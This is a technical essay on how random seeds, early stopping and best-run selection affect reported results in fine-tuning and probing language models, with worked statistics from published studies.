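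Successive halving requires choosing between training many candidates briefly and training fewer candidates for longer. Hyperband avoids this choice by running successive halving several times, starting with a different number of candidates each time. In an example from Li and colleagues, each run trains for at most 81 epochs, and each cut keeps the best third.

| Runs started | First cut after | Runs left after each cut |
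|---|---|---|
| 81 | 1 epoch | 27, 9, 3, 1 |
| 27 | 3 epochs | 9, 3, 1 |
| 9 | 9 epochs | 3, 1 |
| 6 | 27 epochs | 2 |
| 5 | no cut | 5 |

In an experiment on tuning a network that recognizes handwritten digits, the row that starts with 27 runs worked best. Using all five rows did nearly as well, which is useful because a researcher would not have known the best row beforehand.

Cutting weak runs repeatedly may add little over cutting them once. Egele and colleagues tested several methods on 17 tasks, using small networks with random hyperparameters. Successive halving, which cuts repeatedly, offered little or no advantage over a single cut after a fixed number of epochs. Their simplest method trained 200 candidates for one epoch each and then the best three for 100 epochs, which took 500 epochs instead of the 20,000 needed to train every candidate fully. On some tasks, though, cutting after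 just one epoch gave a worse final model.

This supports the single cut in the 2020 scheme, but bad hyperparameters are easier to spot than bad seeds. On some of the 17 tasks, about 80% of the networks did worse than a baseline that always gives the same answer.

Any early cut can lose a run that starts slowly but finishes well. This may have happened in *An Empirical Study on Hyperparameter Optimization for Fine-Tuning Pre-trained Language Models* (Liu and Wang, 2021), which compared random search with ASHA, a version of successive halving that doesn't wait for every run before making a cut. The study fine-tuned RoBERTa and Electra, two successors to BERT. With a budget of about three or four full runs, random search rarely beat ASHA on validation accuracy. With four times that budget, it beat ASHA on all four Electra tasks retested.

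Liu and Wang suggest that ASHA may have stopped good runs that began badly, or may have already tried enough settings with the small budget that it had less to gain from a larger one. Their experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. It also used three repetitions per search and the same seed, 42, throughout, so it is only indirect evidence about choosing seeds.

### Later tests on language models

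In *Augmented SBERT*, Thakur, Reimers and colleagues (2020) applied the scheme to seeds. They fine-tuned SBERT, a version of BERT that turns sentences into vectors for fast comparison. They trained five seeds for 20% of the full run, then finished only the one with the best validation score. This took as much training as 1.8 full runs, instead of five. The scores at the 20% point and at the end had a rank correlation above 0.8.

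The table compares test scores with and without this selection, averaged over ten repetitions. Standard deviations are in brackets. The two similarity tasks use rank correlation times 100, and the other two use F1.

| Task | Training examples | One seed | Best of five seeds after 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of Spanish sentences | 1,400 | 68.4 (5.3) | 72.1 (2.1) |
| Similarity of arguments | 2,471 | 61.2 (1.7) | 63.8 (2.3) |
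| MRPC | 4,340 | 84.4 (0.7) | 84.4 (0.5) |
| Duplicate questions | 10,000 | 73.4 (0.7) | 74.7 (0.3) |

On the three tasks where the test score rose by 1.2 to 3.7 points, the validation score rose by only 0.04 to 0.15. Since Thakur and colleagues selected seeds by validation score, that score should have risen clearly too. Something other than seed selection, perhaps chance, may have produced much of the test gain. The comparison also gives the selected models 1.8 times the computation, so it doesn't show that the scheme beats full runs with the same amount of computation.

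Recent work on larger models stops weak runs much earlier. In *ALTO*, Zuo, Feng and colleagues (2026) tuned LoRA on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They recommend ranking all settings after 5% of training and keeping the best quarter. For 60 settings, this takes at most about as much compute as 17 full runs. In their tests, the setting that eventually won was always in that quarter.

However, they varied hyperparameters. On a set of school mathematics problems, the best settings for one model reached 73.9% accuracy, while the worst often scored 0%. A rule for stopping weak runs early that works with such large differences may not work for seeds whose final scores are a point apart.

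In *LLMZero* (2026), an AI agent reviews each reinforcement-learning run every 15 minutes and stops those that seem unlikely to beat the best finished run. The agent stopped 62.1% of the runs, which saved an estimated 40% to 60% of the computation. These figures don't show how often a stopped run would have become the best.

### What should a paper report?

In the MRPC example, the 11 finished runs had the best early scores of the 41 that started, so their mean will usually be higher than the mean of 41 full runs. Calling the winner "the best of 11 runs" would also hide the 30 abandoned ones. Readers need *t*, *f* and *p* to understand the score and how much compute it took. A researcher who also wants to estimate the mean can finish a few runs chosen at random from all 41.

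Expected-performance curves remain valid only if the researcher fixes the stopping thresholds in advance, as Lourie and colleagues suggest, instead of ranking the runs against each other. For example, a researcher could stop every run that scores below 80% after 30% of training. The usual curve and confidence bands then apply to training with this rule, but the researcher no longer knows the total compute beforehand. If the check comes after a fraction *f* of training and a share *q* of runs passes, each seed uses on average *f* + *q*(1 − *f*) times the compute of a full run.

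None of these tests used probes, which benefit less from stopping weak runs early. Probes are small, and researchers can compute the frozen model's representations once and reuse them for every seed. They can therefore usually finish every run within their budget, which gives them the mean and spread needed to compare layers or models.

### Choosing among checkpoints within a run

Within a single run, a researcher can also save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, and keep the one with the best validation score. Dodge and colleagues compared validating once at the end of training, after each of the three epochs, and ten times per epoch. More frequent validation raised the expected best score and reduced the variation between runs. They recommend validating often because it takes little compute compared with training.

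Part of this improvement is real. A run may do well and then diverge, or it may begin to overfit, improving on the training data while getting worse on new examples. A checkpoint saved before then preserves the better model. When Zuo and colleagues stop an overfitting run, they keep the checkpoint with the lowest validation error.

The rest is luck, because each extra checkpoint is another chance to fit the validation examples by accident. If ten checkpoints were equally good and their measured scores varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the highest score would overstate that checkpoint's performance by about 0.8 points. The real effect is probably smaller, since checkpoints from one run resemble each other and are scored on the same examples.

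Two methods with the same number of runs can have unequal chances of a high score if one is validated more often per run. If a researcher validates 20 runs 30 times each, the reported maximum is the highest of 600 scores, so a paper should give the number of validations per run as well as the number of runs.

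## Does the best seed on validation data stay the best on test data?

The best seed on validation data often isn't the best on test data. Part of the highest validation score is usually luck with the particular validation examples, which doesn't carry over to new data. With the smaller BERT, almost all of the apparent gain from choosing the best seed can be luck, but with the larger BERT, which sometimes fails to train, the differences between seeds are mostly real.

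The best seed's validation score can be partly luck, and expected validation performance includes that luck as if it were improvement. It therefore differs from expected test performance, which is the average score that the run selected by a stated procedure gets on unseen test data.

### How much of the gain is luck?

A run's true accuracy is the score it would get on an unlimited supply of examples from the same source. Its validation score can differ from its true accuracy because the validation set is limited. Reimers and Gurevych (2018), in *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, give the example of two runs that both score 78% on validation data, although one has a true accuracy of 80% and the other 76%. On test data they might score 81% and 75%, and we couldn't tell from the validation scores which run would do better.

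Suppose true accuracy varies between runs with standard deviation *s*, validation scores vary with a larger standard deviation *S*, and both true accuracy and the error in the validation scores are normally distributed. Then a run that scores *a* points above the mean on validation data is, on average, only *a* × *s*²/*S*² points above the mean in true accuracy.

Let *m*(*n*) be the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.16 for five draws and 1.87 for twenty. For the best of *n* runs,

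apparent gain = *m*(*n*) × *S*,

real gain = *m*(*n*) × *s*²/*S*.

If *s* is half of *S*, only a quarter of the apparent gain is real. Trying more seeds raises the apparent and real gains in the same proportion, so it doesn't make the best seed's score more trustworthy.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) tested a similar normal model on choosing prompts instead of seeds. In four experiments, the model predicted gaps of 9.0, 0.9, 7.7 and 1.9 points between the winner's validation score and its score on new data. The observed gaps were 5.5, 0.7, 6.6 and 2.4. The model overestimated the gap when the validation set had only 16 questions and several prompts tied for first place, because a normal distribution doesn't allow for ties.

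Luck affects validation scores less when there are more examples, because its standard deviation shrinks with the square root of their number. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured the effect of reporting the best of ten seeds on about 2,000 tabular datasets with a median of about 1,900 rows. Choosing the best seed raised AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, by 0.045 on average. The inflation vanished by about 5,000 rows. Roth estimates that about 90% of such gains are noise, but the estimate assumes that seeds don't differ in real quality, so it isn't evidence for that assumption.

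### How can anyone measure true variation?

Testing many runs on one test set makes it possible to estimate how much true accuracy varies between them, even though true accuracy can't be observed directly. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, does this by checking whether a run's errors on different examples are correlated. If some runs are really better than others, a run that gets one example right is more likely to get others right too, whereas if all runs are equally good, a run's results on different examples are independent.

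In Jordan's example, 36.2% of 60,000 runs classified one test image correctly, and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the two results were independent, 21.97% of runs would get both right. The actual share was 21.83%, so success on one image barely predicted success on the other.

The estimate of the true variance is

*s*² = *N*/(*N* − 1) × [variance of the error rate between runs − (1/*N*²) × Σ *ε*ᵢ(1 − *ε*ᵢ)],

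where *N* is the number of test examples and *ε*ᵢ is the share of runs that get example *i* wrong. The sum gives the variance that independent coin tosses would produce, and anything above it is evidence of real differences. The table shows the results for an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and for two sizes of BERT fine-tuned on MRPC. The last column is calculated from the other two.

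| Model | Runs | Observed standard deviation | Estimated true standard deviation | Share of variance that is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, 4 epochs | 60,000 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 86% |
| Image classifier, 64 epochs | 60,000 | 0.149 | 0.033 | 5% |
| BERT-base | 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.21 | 7% |
| BERT-large | 1,000 | 2.24 | 2.08 | 86% |

Image classifiers differed in real quality after four epochs of training but were nearly equal after 64, even though the test-set scores of the luckiest and unluckiest runs still differed by 1.4 points.

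Jordan confirmed this without the formula by splitting the 10,000 test images into two halves. Among the fully trained classifiers, the best quarter on the first half scored only 0.02 points above average on the second half, which is one image in 5,000. The best single run on the first half was no better than average on the second.

### BERT-base: 1.5 points on paper, 0.1 in fact

Jordan also checked whether BERT-base seeds that do well on validation data do well on test data. The 15% of runs with the best validation scores scored only 0.09 points above average on the test set.

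The normal model gives the same answer. The top 15% of a normal distribution averages 1.55 standard deviations above the mean, so the predicted real gain is 1.55 × 0.21²/0.80, or about 0.09 points. For the best of 20 seeds, the apparent gain is 1.87 × 0.80, or about 1.5 points, and the real gain is about 0.1. Going from 20 seeds to 100 would add another half point to the best seed's validation score and about 0.04 points to its true accuracy.

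These figures assume that luck has the same standard deviation on the validation and test sets. But Jordan measured the 0.80 on 1,725 test examples, and MRPC has only about 400 validation examples, so luck should vary about twice as much on the validation set. With 20 seeds, adjusting for this raises the apparent gain to about 3 points and halves the real gain to about 0.05 points.

The adjusted model predicts a gain of 0.04 points for the top 15%, while the simpler calculation predicts 0.09. The data can't distinguish between these predictions, because the average of 150 runs has a standard error of about 0.06 points. The simpler calculation's close match with the data is therefore partly a coincidence, but both predictions imply that choosing a seed for BERT-base has almost no benefit.

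### Why is BERT-large different?

BERT-large had about 100 times as much true variance as BERT-base on the same task. Jordan found a clear correlation between BERT-large's validation and test scores, and concluded that rerunning it and keeping the best run, as Dodge and colleagues did in 2020, can produce a better model.

The normal model is unsuitable for BERT-large's numbers, however. With *s* = 2.08 and *S* = 2.24, it predicts a real gain of 3.6 points from the best of 20 seeds, but this assumes that true accuracy follows a bell curve, with as many unusually good runs as unusually bad ones. Accuracy in Jordan's runs could vary by more than 15 points, which suggests that some of them diverged. Diverged runs fall far below the rest, and no runs are equally far above.

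Suppose that 2% of runs diverge and score 15 points lower, and that all the others are equally good. The true standard deviation is then 2.1 points, almost exactly Jordan's estimate, but choosing the best seed beats the average run by only 0.3 points because it only avoids the failures. The real distribution probably lies between this case and a bell curve.

The distinction affects how many seeds are worth running. If the aim is only to avoid a rare failure, two or three runs are nearly always enough. Jordan's runs also started at the highest learning rate, without the gradual increase that Mosbach and colleagues found to help, so a better training setup might prevent many of the failures.

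### How good was the best RTE run of 2020?

The best of the 625 runs on RTE scored 77.3% on validation data, about seven points above earlier published results for the same model. Dodge and colleagues reported only validation scores, so the run's test accuracy isn't in the paper. But we can estimate how high the best score could have been by luck alone.

Jordan derived a formula for this chance variation in tasks with two labels. If all runs are equally good, the variance in their accuracy on *N* examples is about half the error rate divided by *N*. The formula assumes that the runs' votes are well calibrated. For example, of the images that 35% of runs label "cat", about 35% should be cats. The formula closely matched the variation on 511 two-label tasks that Jordan made from CIFAR-10.

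For RTE, with 277 validation examples and an error rate of 30%, the formula gives a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The highest of 625 normal draws lies on average about 3.1 standard deviations above the mean. So if every run had a true accuracy of exactly 70%, the luckiest run should score about 77%, almost the score Dodge and colleagues found.

This calculation doesn't prove that the gain was all luck, because the formula may not hold for BERT on RTE. In the most stable recipe that Zhang and colleagues tested, RTE scores had a standard deviation of 1.3 points, less than the formula gives. At that spread, the best of 625 runs would score about four points above the mean. But if the published score is the highest from roughly 30 validation checks in each run, it was selected from more than 625 scores, so luck could have raised it further.

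The 77.3% therefore supports Dodge and colleagues' warning about comparing published scores, but it is poor evidence that BERT-large can reach 77% on new RTE examples.

### What if the test data come from a different source?

When validation and test examples come from different sources, seeds can differ more in real quality, but the validation scores may not show which seed is better. Jordan trained 1,000 image classifiers on ImageNet, a large set of photographs. Their true accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.034 points on ordinary ImageNet images and 0.257 points on sketches of the same kinds of objects. The 100 BERT models of McCoy and colleagues were a more extreme case, differing mainly on sentences designed to expose shortcuts.

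In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained probes on the internal representations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained each type of probe with 100 seeds and kept the one with the lowest validation loss, a weighted average of the rates of false alarms and missed attacks. They deliberately used test data that differed from the validation data. For example, only the test data included very long prompts.

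Choosing the seed with the lowest validation loss, instead of the seed with the median validation loss among the 100, reduced the test loss by 0.008 on average across the types of probe. The median reduction was only 0.003, so a few types accounted for much of the average. Changing the type of probe reduced the test loss far more. With the median seed, the test loss was 0.064 for the simplest linear probe and 0.025 for the best type. That difference of 0.039 is 13 times the median reduction from choosing the best seed and about five times the average reduction.

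Kramár and colleagues advise working on the probe's design before tuning seeds, but still training several seeds because results can vary substantially between them. Their evidence supports this advice for their own task, where the linear probe performed poorly on long prompts. When two designs perform more similarly, the seed could matter as much as the design.

They also found that the seed with the lowest test loss was often much better than the one they had chosen, and they suggest that better validation data might narrow the gap. Some of the gap would remain, because the lowest test loss among 100 seeds is partly due to chance. Even if all 100 seeds were equally good, the lowest loss would be about 2.5 standard deviations below the average.

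### When is it legitimate to choose a seed?

Choosing the best seed is legitimate when someone needs one model to use. At worst it wastes computation, since a seed that won by luck is still, on average, no worse than any other. But an estimate of the chosen model's performance has to come from examples that weren't used to choose it. In *We Need to Talk About train-dev-test Splits*, van der Goot points out that many researchers now use the same validation data both to choose a model during training and to compare versions of it, which makes the scores too high.

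Someone who has already trained models with several seeds can also combine their predictions by voting, which Bethard lists as another safe use of seeds. Voting can help even when no seed is better than the others, because the models make different mistakes. When Jordan trained image classifiers without the usual random changes to the training images, single models averaged 87.5% accuracy and a large group reached 91.2% by voting. However, every model has to process every input.

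Private training is an exception. Some methods add random noise during training to prevent anyone from using the finished model to work out whether a particular person's data was in the training set. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) explains that the seed determines this noise. If an attacker knows or can repeat the rule for choosing the seed, the noise becomes easier to predict and the privacy guarantee fails. The seed therefore has to be truly random, even when someone only wants a single model to use.

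### Why does choosing the best seed mislead in comparisons?

A reader comparing methods, however, wants to know how each will perform with a new seed. Comparing each method's best validation score is the worst option, because it favors whichever team tried more seeds.

Comparing the winners' test scores removes this bias, but a single run still represents each method. Reimers and Gurevych measured the consequences by comparing a method with itself. They trained the same tagging network 100,000 times on each of seven tasks and divided the runs into two groups, as if they came from two methods. Then they measured how often the difference was significant at the 5% level. A sound procedure should find a significant difference in about 5% of comparisons. These are four of the seven tasks.

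| Task | Rank correlation of validation and test scores | One run each | Best of 50 runs each | Mean of 25 runs each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names in English news | 0.23 | 31% | 22% | 5% |
| Names in German news | 0.42 | 33% | 26% | 5% |
| Events (ACE 2005) | 0.24 | 34% | 29% | 5% |
| Events (TempEval 3) | −0.02 | 11% | 9% | 5% |

Choosing the best of 50 runs helped only a little, and for English names the rate was still 21% with 100 runs. The significance test correctly showed that one trained model was better than another, but it was a mistake to conclude from this that one method was better.

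These results don't fit Jordan's view that the runs are equally good, since equally good models should differ significantly only about 5% of the time. The tagging runs seem to have differed in real quality on the test data, but their validation scores barely reflected those differences. One possible reason is that the validation and test texts were different enough for a seed to do well on one but not the other. Small validation sets may also have contributed, and Reimers and Gurevych recommend making them about as large as the test set.

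Bethard argues instead that researchers should tune the seed like any other hyperparameter, because a method with an untuned seed will look worse than it could be. To compare the best models of two methods, he suggests resampling the test set to see whether the difference could be due to chance. This is essentially the procedure that failed for Reimers and Gurevych. It does show which of two finished models is better, which may be enough for a competition, but not which method another team should use. There is also almost nothing to gain from tuning the seed for runs like those of BERT-base.

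Researchers can also cheat by reporting only the few seeds that make a new method look better than its rival, which the study of private training calls "seed hacking". In the study's simulations, this easily produced false discoveries under a common check, which counts a method as better if its mean minus one standard deviation is higher than the rival's mean plus one standard deviation. A paired t-test, which compares the two methods seed by seed, gave far fewer false discoveries but didn't eliminate them.

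Averaging over all seeds avoids the selection problem, but the average needs enough runs to be reliable. On English named entity recognition, Reimers and Gurevych found that 95% of the differences between two single runs of the same method were below 0.83 points. When they compared means of ten runs instead, that threshold fell to 0.26 points. On the same dataset, the published gap between Ma and Hovy's system and that of Lample and colleagues was 0.27 points.

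## Why can a probing result from a single run mislead?

Many probing claims rest on gaps between layers or models that are no larger than the difference between two runs of the same probe. In one well-known example, a probe predicts parts of speech best from layer 1 of ELMo with one seed and from layer 2 with another. Some probes' results barely change with the seed, while others vary a lot, especially on data unlike their training data.

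### What is left to chance when the model is frozen?

Because the language model is frozen, a new seed changes only the probe's initialization and data order and, in some studies, the data split.

The rule for ending training can add to these differences. Voita and Titov halved the learning rate after every epoch without a new lowest validation loss and stopped training after four such epochs in a row. Two probes that differ only in seed can therefore train for different numbers of epochs.

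The scores of the part-of-speech probes differed by only 0.1 to 0.2 points between seeds, far less than BERT's scores did in the fine-tuning experiments. But the gaps between layers can be just as small.

### One seed favors layer 1, another favors layer 2

Voita and Titov trained these probes with five seeds and give exact accuracies for two of them.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
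| Seed 1 | 97.48% | 97.31% | Layer 1 ahead by 0.17 points |
| Seed 0 | 97.38% | 97.48% | Layer 2 ahead by 0.10 points |

On 56,684 test words, these leads amount to about 96 and 57 words. A significance test might not have revealed the problem. McNemar's test, a common choice for comparing two classifiers, uses only the examples that exactly one of them gets right. Suppose this happens on 1% of the test words, or 567 words. If the two probes were equally good, the lead would have a standard deviation of √567, or about 24 words. Both leads would then be significant at the 5% level, in opposite directions. As with Reimers and Gurevych's tagging networks, the test would correctly compare two trained probes, but it would not justify a conclusion about the layers.

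More runs help. Voita and Titov also list accuracies for ten probe designs, with one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. Layer 1 is ahead in all ten, by 0.2 to 0.7 points (0.5 on average). This is fairly good evidence that layer 1 has a small real lead, although ten designs are not the same as ten seeds of one design. Accuracy can therefore rank the two layers, but not reliably from a single run.

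### Why don't control tasks separate the layers?

Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to address a different problem. A probe with high accuracy may have learned the task on its own instead of reading the answer from the representation. To check for this, they gave each distinct word the same random part-of-speech tag in every sentence, drawing common tags more often, as in the real data. The representations can't contain these invented tags, so a probe can only succeed by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag.

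Hewitt and Liang define "selectivity" as a probe's accuracy on real tags minus its accuracy on random tags, and they recommend choosing the probe design that maximizes it. These are the results for Voita and Titov's main probe, with selectivity calculated from the other two rows.

| | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on real tags | 93.7% | 97.5% | 97.3% |
| Accuracy on random tags | 96.3% | 91.9% | 89.4% |
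| Selectivity | −2.6 | 5.6 | 7.9 |

On layer 0, the probe did better on the random tags than on the real ones, so its 93.7% accuracy on the real tags is weak evidence that the layer encodes parts of speech. A smaller probe can memorize less. With one hidden layer of 50 units, accuracy on the random tags fell to 92.7% for layer 0, 82.0% for layer 1 and 75.0% for layer 2.

Shrinking the probe hardly affects its accuracy on real tags, so the accuracies for layers 1 and 2 stay close together. In Hewitt and Liang's tuned setting, they were 97.3% and 97.0%.

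Ranking the layers by selectivity wouldn't solve the problem either. Layer 2 is 2.3 points more selective, but only because random tags are harder to learn from it. The difference reflects how hard it is to recognize individual words from the layer, not how clearly it encodes parts of speech.

### Measuring description length instead of accuracy

Voita and Titov propose replacing accuracy with description length, the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the representations. If the sender and receiver share a probe that gives the correct label a probability of *p*, sending that label costs −log₂ *p* bits. This is 1 bit for a probability of 50% and 0.15 bits for 90%. The cost of all the labels is

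−Σ log₂ *p*(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ),

where *x*ᵢ is a representation and *y*ᵢ its label. This is the usual training loss of a probe, measured in bits.

The receiver doesn't have the trained probe, so the description length must include the bits needed to send it. A complicated probe that memorizes the labels therefore gets a long description even if its accuracy is high. Voita and Titov calculate the number of bits in two ways.

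The variational code sends the probe's weights explicitly.

1. The sender and receiver agree on a probe design and on a prior α, a probability distribution for the weights before training.
2. Training finds a second distribution, β, instead of a single value for each weight. If a weight can vary without harming the predictions, the sender can describe it less precisely, which takes fewer bits.
3. The description length is KL(β ‖ α) − E[Σ log₂ *p*(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ)]. The first term measures how far β has moved from the prior and gives the cost of the weights. The second is the cost of the labels, averaged over weights drawn from β.

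Training minimizes this total directly, and the prior encourages it to remove units the probe doesn't need. For layer 1, the probe kept only 55 and 35 of the 1,000 units in its two hidden layers when it learned the real tags, compared with 272 and 260 for the random tags.

The online code avoids sending any weights.

1. The sender and receiver agree on a probe design, a training procedure and a random seed.
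2. The sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels without a probe, at log₂ 45 bits each, or about 5.5 bits, because there are 45 possible tags.
3. Both train the same probe on those labels. The sender uses it to encode the next labels, up to 0.2% of the data.
4. They train a new probe on all the labels sent so far and repeat the process, roughly doubling the amount of data each time until everything has been sent.

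Here the probe's size is counted only indirectly, because labels take more bits to send while the probes have few examples to learn from. Suppose there are eight labels of two kinds, and the first two take 1 bit each. With one representation, the first probe gives the correct label a probability of 60% for each of the next two, and the last probe gives it 80% for each of the final four. Sending all eight labels then takes 4.8 bits. With another representation, the first probe is still guessing at 50%, but the last one also reaches 80%. The total rises to 5.3 bits because this representation needed more examples, even though the final probes are equally good.

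### Why was description length stable over five seeds?

The table gives Voita and Titov's description lengths in kilobits of 1,024 bits. Sending the 950,028 training labels without any probe would take about 5,100 kilobits.

| | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational code, real tags | 163 | 85 | 103 |
| Variational code, random tags | 267 | 470 | 612 |
| Online code, real tags | 173 | 96 | 115 |
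| Online code, random tags | 302 | 515 | 717 |

Both codes are about 17% shorter for layer 1 than for layer 2. Judged by code length, the real tags are also easier to learn from layer 0 than the random ones, although accuracy suggested the opposite. The layers' code lengths stayed well separated across the five seeds.

The definitions suggest why. Accuracy measures only whether each answer is right, and both layers score close to the maximum. Description length also reflects how confident the probe is and how much effort it took to learn the task, and the layers differ much more in these respects. The online code also adds up the results of ten probes over 950,028 words, which reduces the effect of luck in any one probe. Voita and Titov didn't test which of these reasons matters most.

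Description length can still give unclear results when the gap is small. The five-seed test covered only part-of-speech tagging. In a separate experiment, the two codes disagreed about the better layer on two of seven tasks. On one of these, recognizing names, the variational code took 27 kilobits for layer 1 and 30 for layer 2, while the online code took 27 and 26.

The codes also depend on choices that researchers don't have to make when measuring accuracy. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) found in *On the data requirements of probing* that with a uniform prior the variational probe usually gave every input the same label. They also point out that the online code depends on the order of the examples. Its early probes sometimes did worse than no probe, especially when the first examples contained too many of one label.

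### When does the probe's seed hardly matter?

The initialization and data order have no effect on the result if the training problem has only one solution and training reaches it. Logistic regression with an L2 penalty is the standard example. It chooses the weights *w* that minimize

−Σ log *p*(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ, *w*) + λ‖*w*‖²,

where λ sets how strongly the penalty discourages large weights. The first term is convex, which means that it has no separate valleys where training could get stuck. The penalty makes the whole expression strictly convex, so it has exactly one minimum. A hundred seeds would give the same probe a hundred times, and their tiny standard deviation would only confirm that the optimizer works.

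A researcher has to vary the data to learn anything about how reliable such a probe is. Cho, Wu and colleagues did this in *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) with probes that detect whether an answer is correct. They used L2-regularized logistic regression on 11 language models with up to 14 billion parameters, with three seeds to split the questions into training and test sets. The probes' AUC ranged from 0.80 to 0.97 across models, and its standard deviation across seeds was below 0.02 for 10 of the 11.

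An even simpler probe averages the representations of correct and incorrect answers separately, then checks which average a new answer is closer to. After a projection to eight dimensions, its AUC was within 0.02 of the logistic regression's on the nine models compared. This probe has no training seed because computing averages doesn't require random starting weights.

Adding a hidden layer to a probe means its training loss can have many local minima, so training is no longer guaranteed to lead to a single solution. The results can still vary little across seeds, as in Voita and Titov, where they differed by 0.1 to 0.2 points.

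A linear probe can also depend on its seed if it has no penalty on its weights or if training ends too soon. When a probe has more weights than training examples, many sets of weights usually fit the training data perfectly. Without a penalty, the set that training reaches depends on the random starting weights, so two probes that agree on every training example can disagree on a new one.

Many studies don't train their linear probes to convergence. For example, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, stopped theirs according to the validation loss. Stopping early can improve accuracy on new data, but the result then depends on the path training took.

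Zhu and colleagues found an outlier among their logistic regression probes on BERT, and they discuss local minima and failed runs as possible causes of such results. Logistic regression has no local minima worse than the global minimum, so a failed run is the more likely cause.

In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), the choice of seed could have changed the order in which a model appeared to develop two abilities. The study trained linear probes on 37 published pretraining checkpoints of the one-billion-parameter model OLMo-2, for a fixed 50 epochs without a regularization penalty. One probe classified actions as moral or immoral from their context, such as lying to protect someone or lying to humiliate them. Averaged over four seeds, it first succeeded at pretraining step 5,000, before a grammar probe succeeded at step 6,000. With single seeds,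 the moral probe first succeeded anywhere from step 4,000 to step 7,000, so one run could have put it after the grammar probe. Reblitz-Richardson doesn't rely on this order and instead tests whether the moral probe works on kinds of sentences absent from its training data.

### Probes vary more on unfamiliar data

A probe that gives stable results on familiar data may become unreliable on other data. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained nonlinear probes on the internal representations of Llama-3.1-8B to predict whether its answers were reliable. They measured how well the probes ranked unreliable answers above reliable ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is random and negative scores are worse than random.

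The main results come from a single seed, but some of the tests on SciQ, a set of science questions, were repeated with five.

| Probe and training data | Single seed | Mean of five seeds | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer, trained on SciQ | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.03 |
| Middle layer, trained on a mix of other datasets | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.07 |
| Middle layer, trained on a different task | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
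| Top layer, trained on SciQ | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.03 |
| Top layer, trained on a mix of other datasets | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Top layer, trained on a different task | −0.33 | −0.02 | 0.18 |

For both layers, the standard deviation was at least three times as large after training on a different task as after training on SciQ. A reader who saw only the single seed would conclude that the top-layer probe ranks answers much worse than chance after training on a different task, but the five-seed mean suggests that the probe has learned nothing useful for SciQ.

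The single seed also exaggerated the middle layer's advantage on a different task, giving a gap of 0.68 when the average across seeds was 0.31. The average gap is still more than three times its standard error of about 0.09, so the middle layer is probably better.

Stacey and colleagues conclude that the overall decline on unfamiliar data is the same across seeds, and their figures support this. Averaging over three datasets also reduced the standard deviation of the middle-layer probe's score on a different task from 0.10 to 0.05. Even then, the difference in score between two such probes, each trained once, would have a standard deviation of about 0.07. Their single-seed results are therefore better evidence for the overall decline than for a ranking of similar methods.

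A convex probe can be unstable on unfamiliar data too. When Cho and colleagues tested probes on a dataset they weren't trained on, the standard deviation across seeds rose to about 0.20 AUC for Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B, possibly, they suggest, because of a mismatch between the datasets and those models. With that spread, a probe whose average AUC is 0.5, or chance, could easily score 0.3 or 0.7 in a single run. One researcher might then report that the probe transfers to new data, and another that it gets the answers backwards.

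A likely reason is that the training data leave part of the probe undetermined. Several probes can separate the training classes equally well but rely on different features of the representation. These probes give nearly the same answers on examples similar to the training data, but can disagree when those features behave differently. In Cho and colleagues' study, the best directions for separating correct from incorrect answers on two of the datasets were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0.08. For the five instruction-tuned models tested, training on several datasets together raised the average AUC on unseen datasets from 0.39–0.66 to 0.73–0.91.

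### A probe tested on 48 sentences

Small test sets make it hard to tell whether a probe is sensitive to its seed or performing at chance. In *Encoded but Not Decoded*, Lu, Wang and Huang (2026) probed language models for who performs an action. For example, Mary would leave in "John told Mary to leave", but John would leave in "John promised Mary to leave". They wrote 48 such sentences in English, Chinese and German. They trained each probe on 47 sentences, tested it on the remaining one and repeated this for every sentence, so the score can change only in steps of 1/48, or about 2.1 percentage points.

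For the base version of Gemma-4 E4B, three seeds gave accuracies of 0.604, 0.479 and 0.625. The table gives the scores for all seven models as the number of correct sentences.

| Model | Seed 1729 | Seed 2718 | Seed 3141 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B Instruct | 48 | 47 | 47 |
| Qwen3-0.6B Base | 45 | 45 | 43 |
| Qwen3-0.6B Instruct | 40 | 39 | 43 |
| Llama-3.2-1B Base | 39 | 40 | 40 |
| Llama-3.2-1B Instruct | 30 | 30 | 30 |
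| Gemma-4 E4B Base | 29 | 23 | 30 |
| Gemma-4 E4B Instruct | 31 | 29 | 35 |

The 15-point range for Gemma-4 E4B Base is a difference of seven sentences. Guessing would get 24 right on average, with a standard deviation of 3.5, so three independent sets of guesses could easily produce 29, 23 and 30. Guessing would get at least 30 right about 6% of the time. Lu and colleagues also searched many layers and combinations of features for the best score, which makes a lucky result more likely. These scores don't show that the probe reads anything from this model.

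The probes are logistic regressions, but Lu and colleagues used no penalty and stopped training after 100 epochs. They had only 47 training sentences and far more features, so the seed could well have influenced the results.

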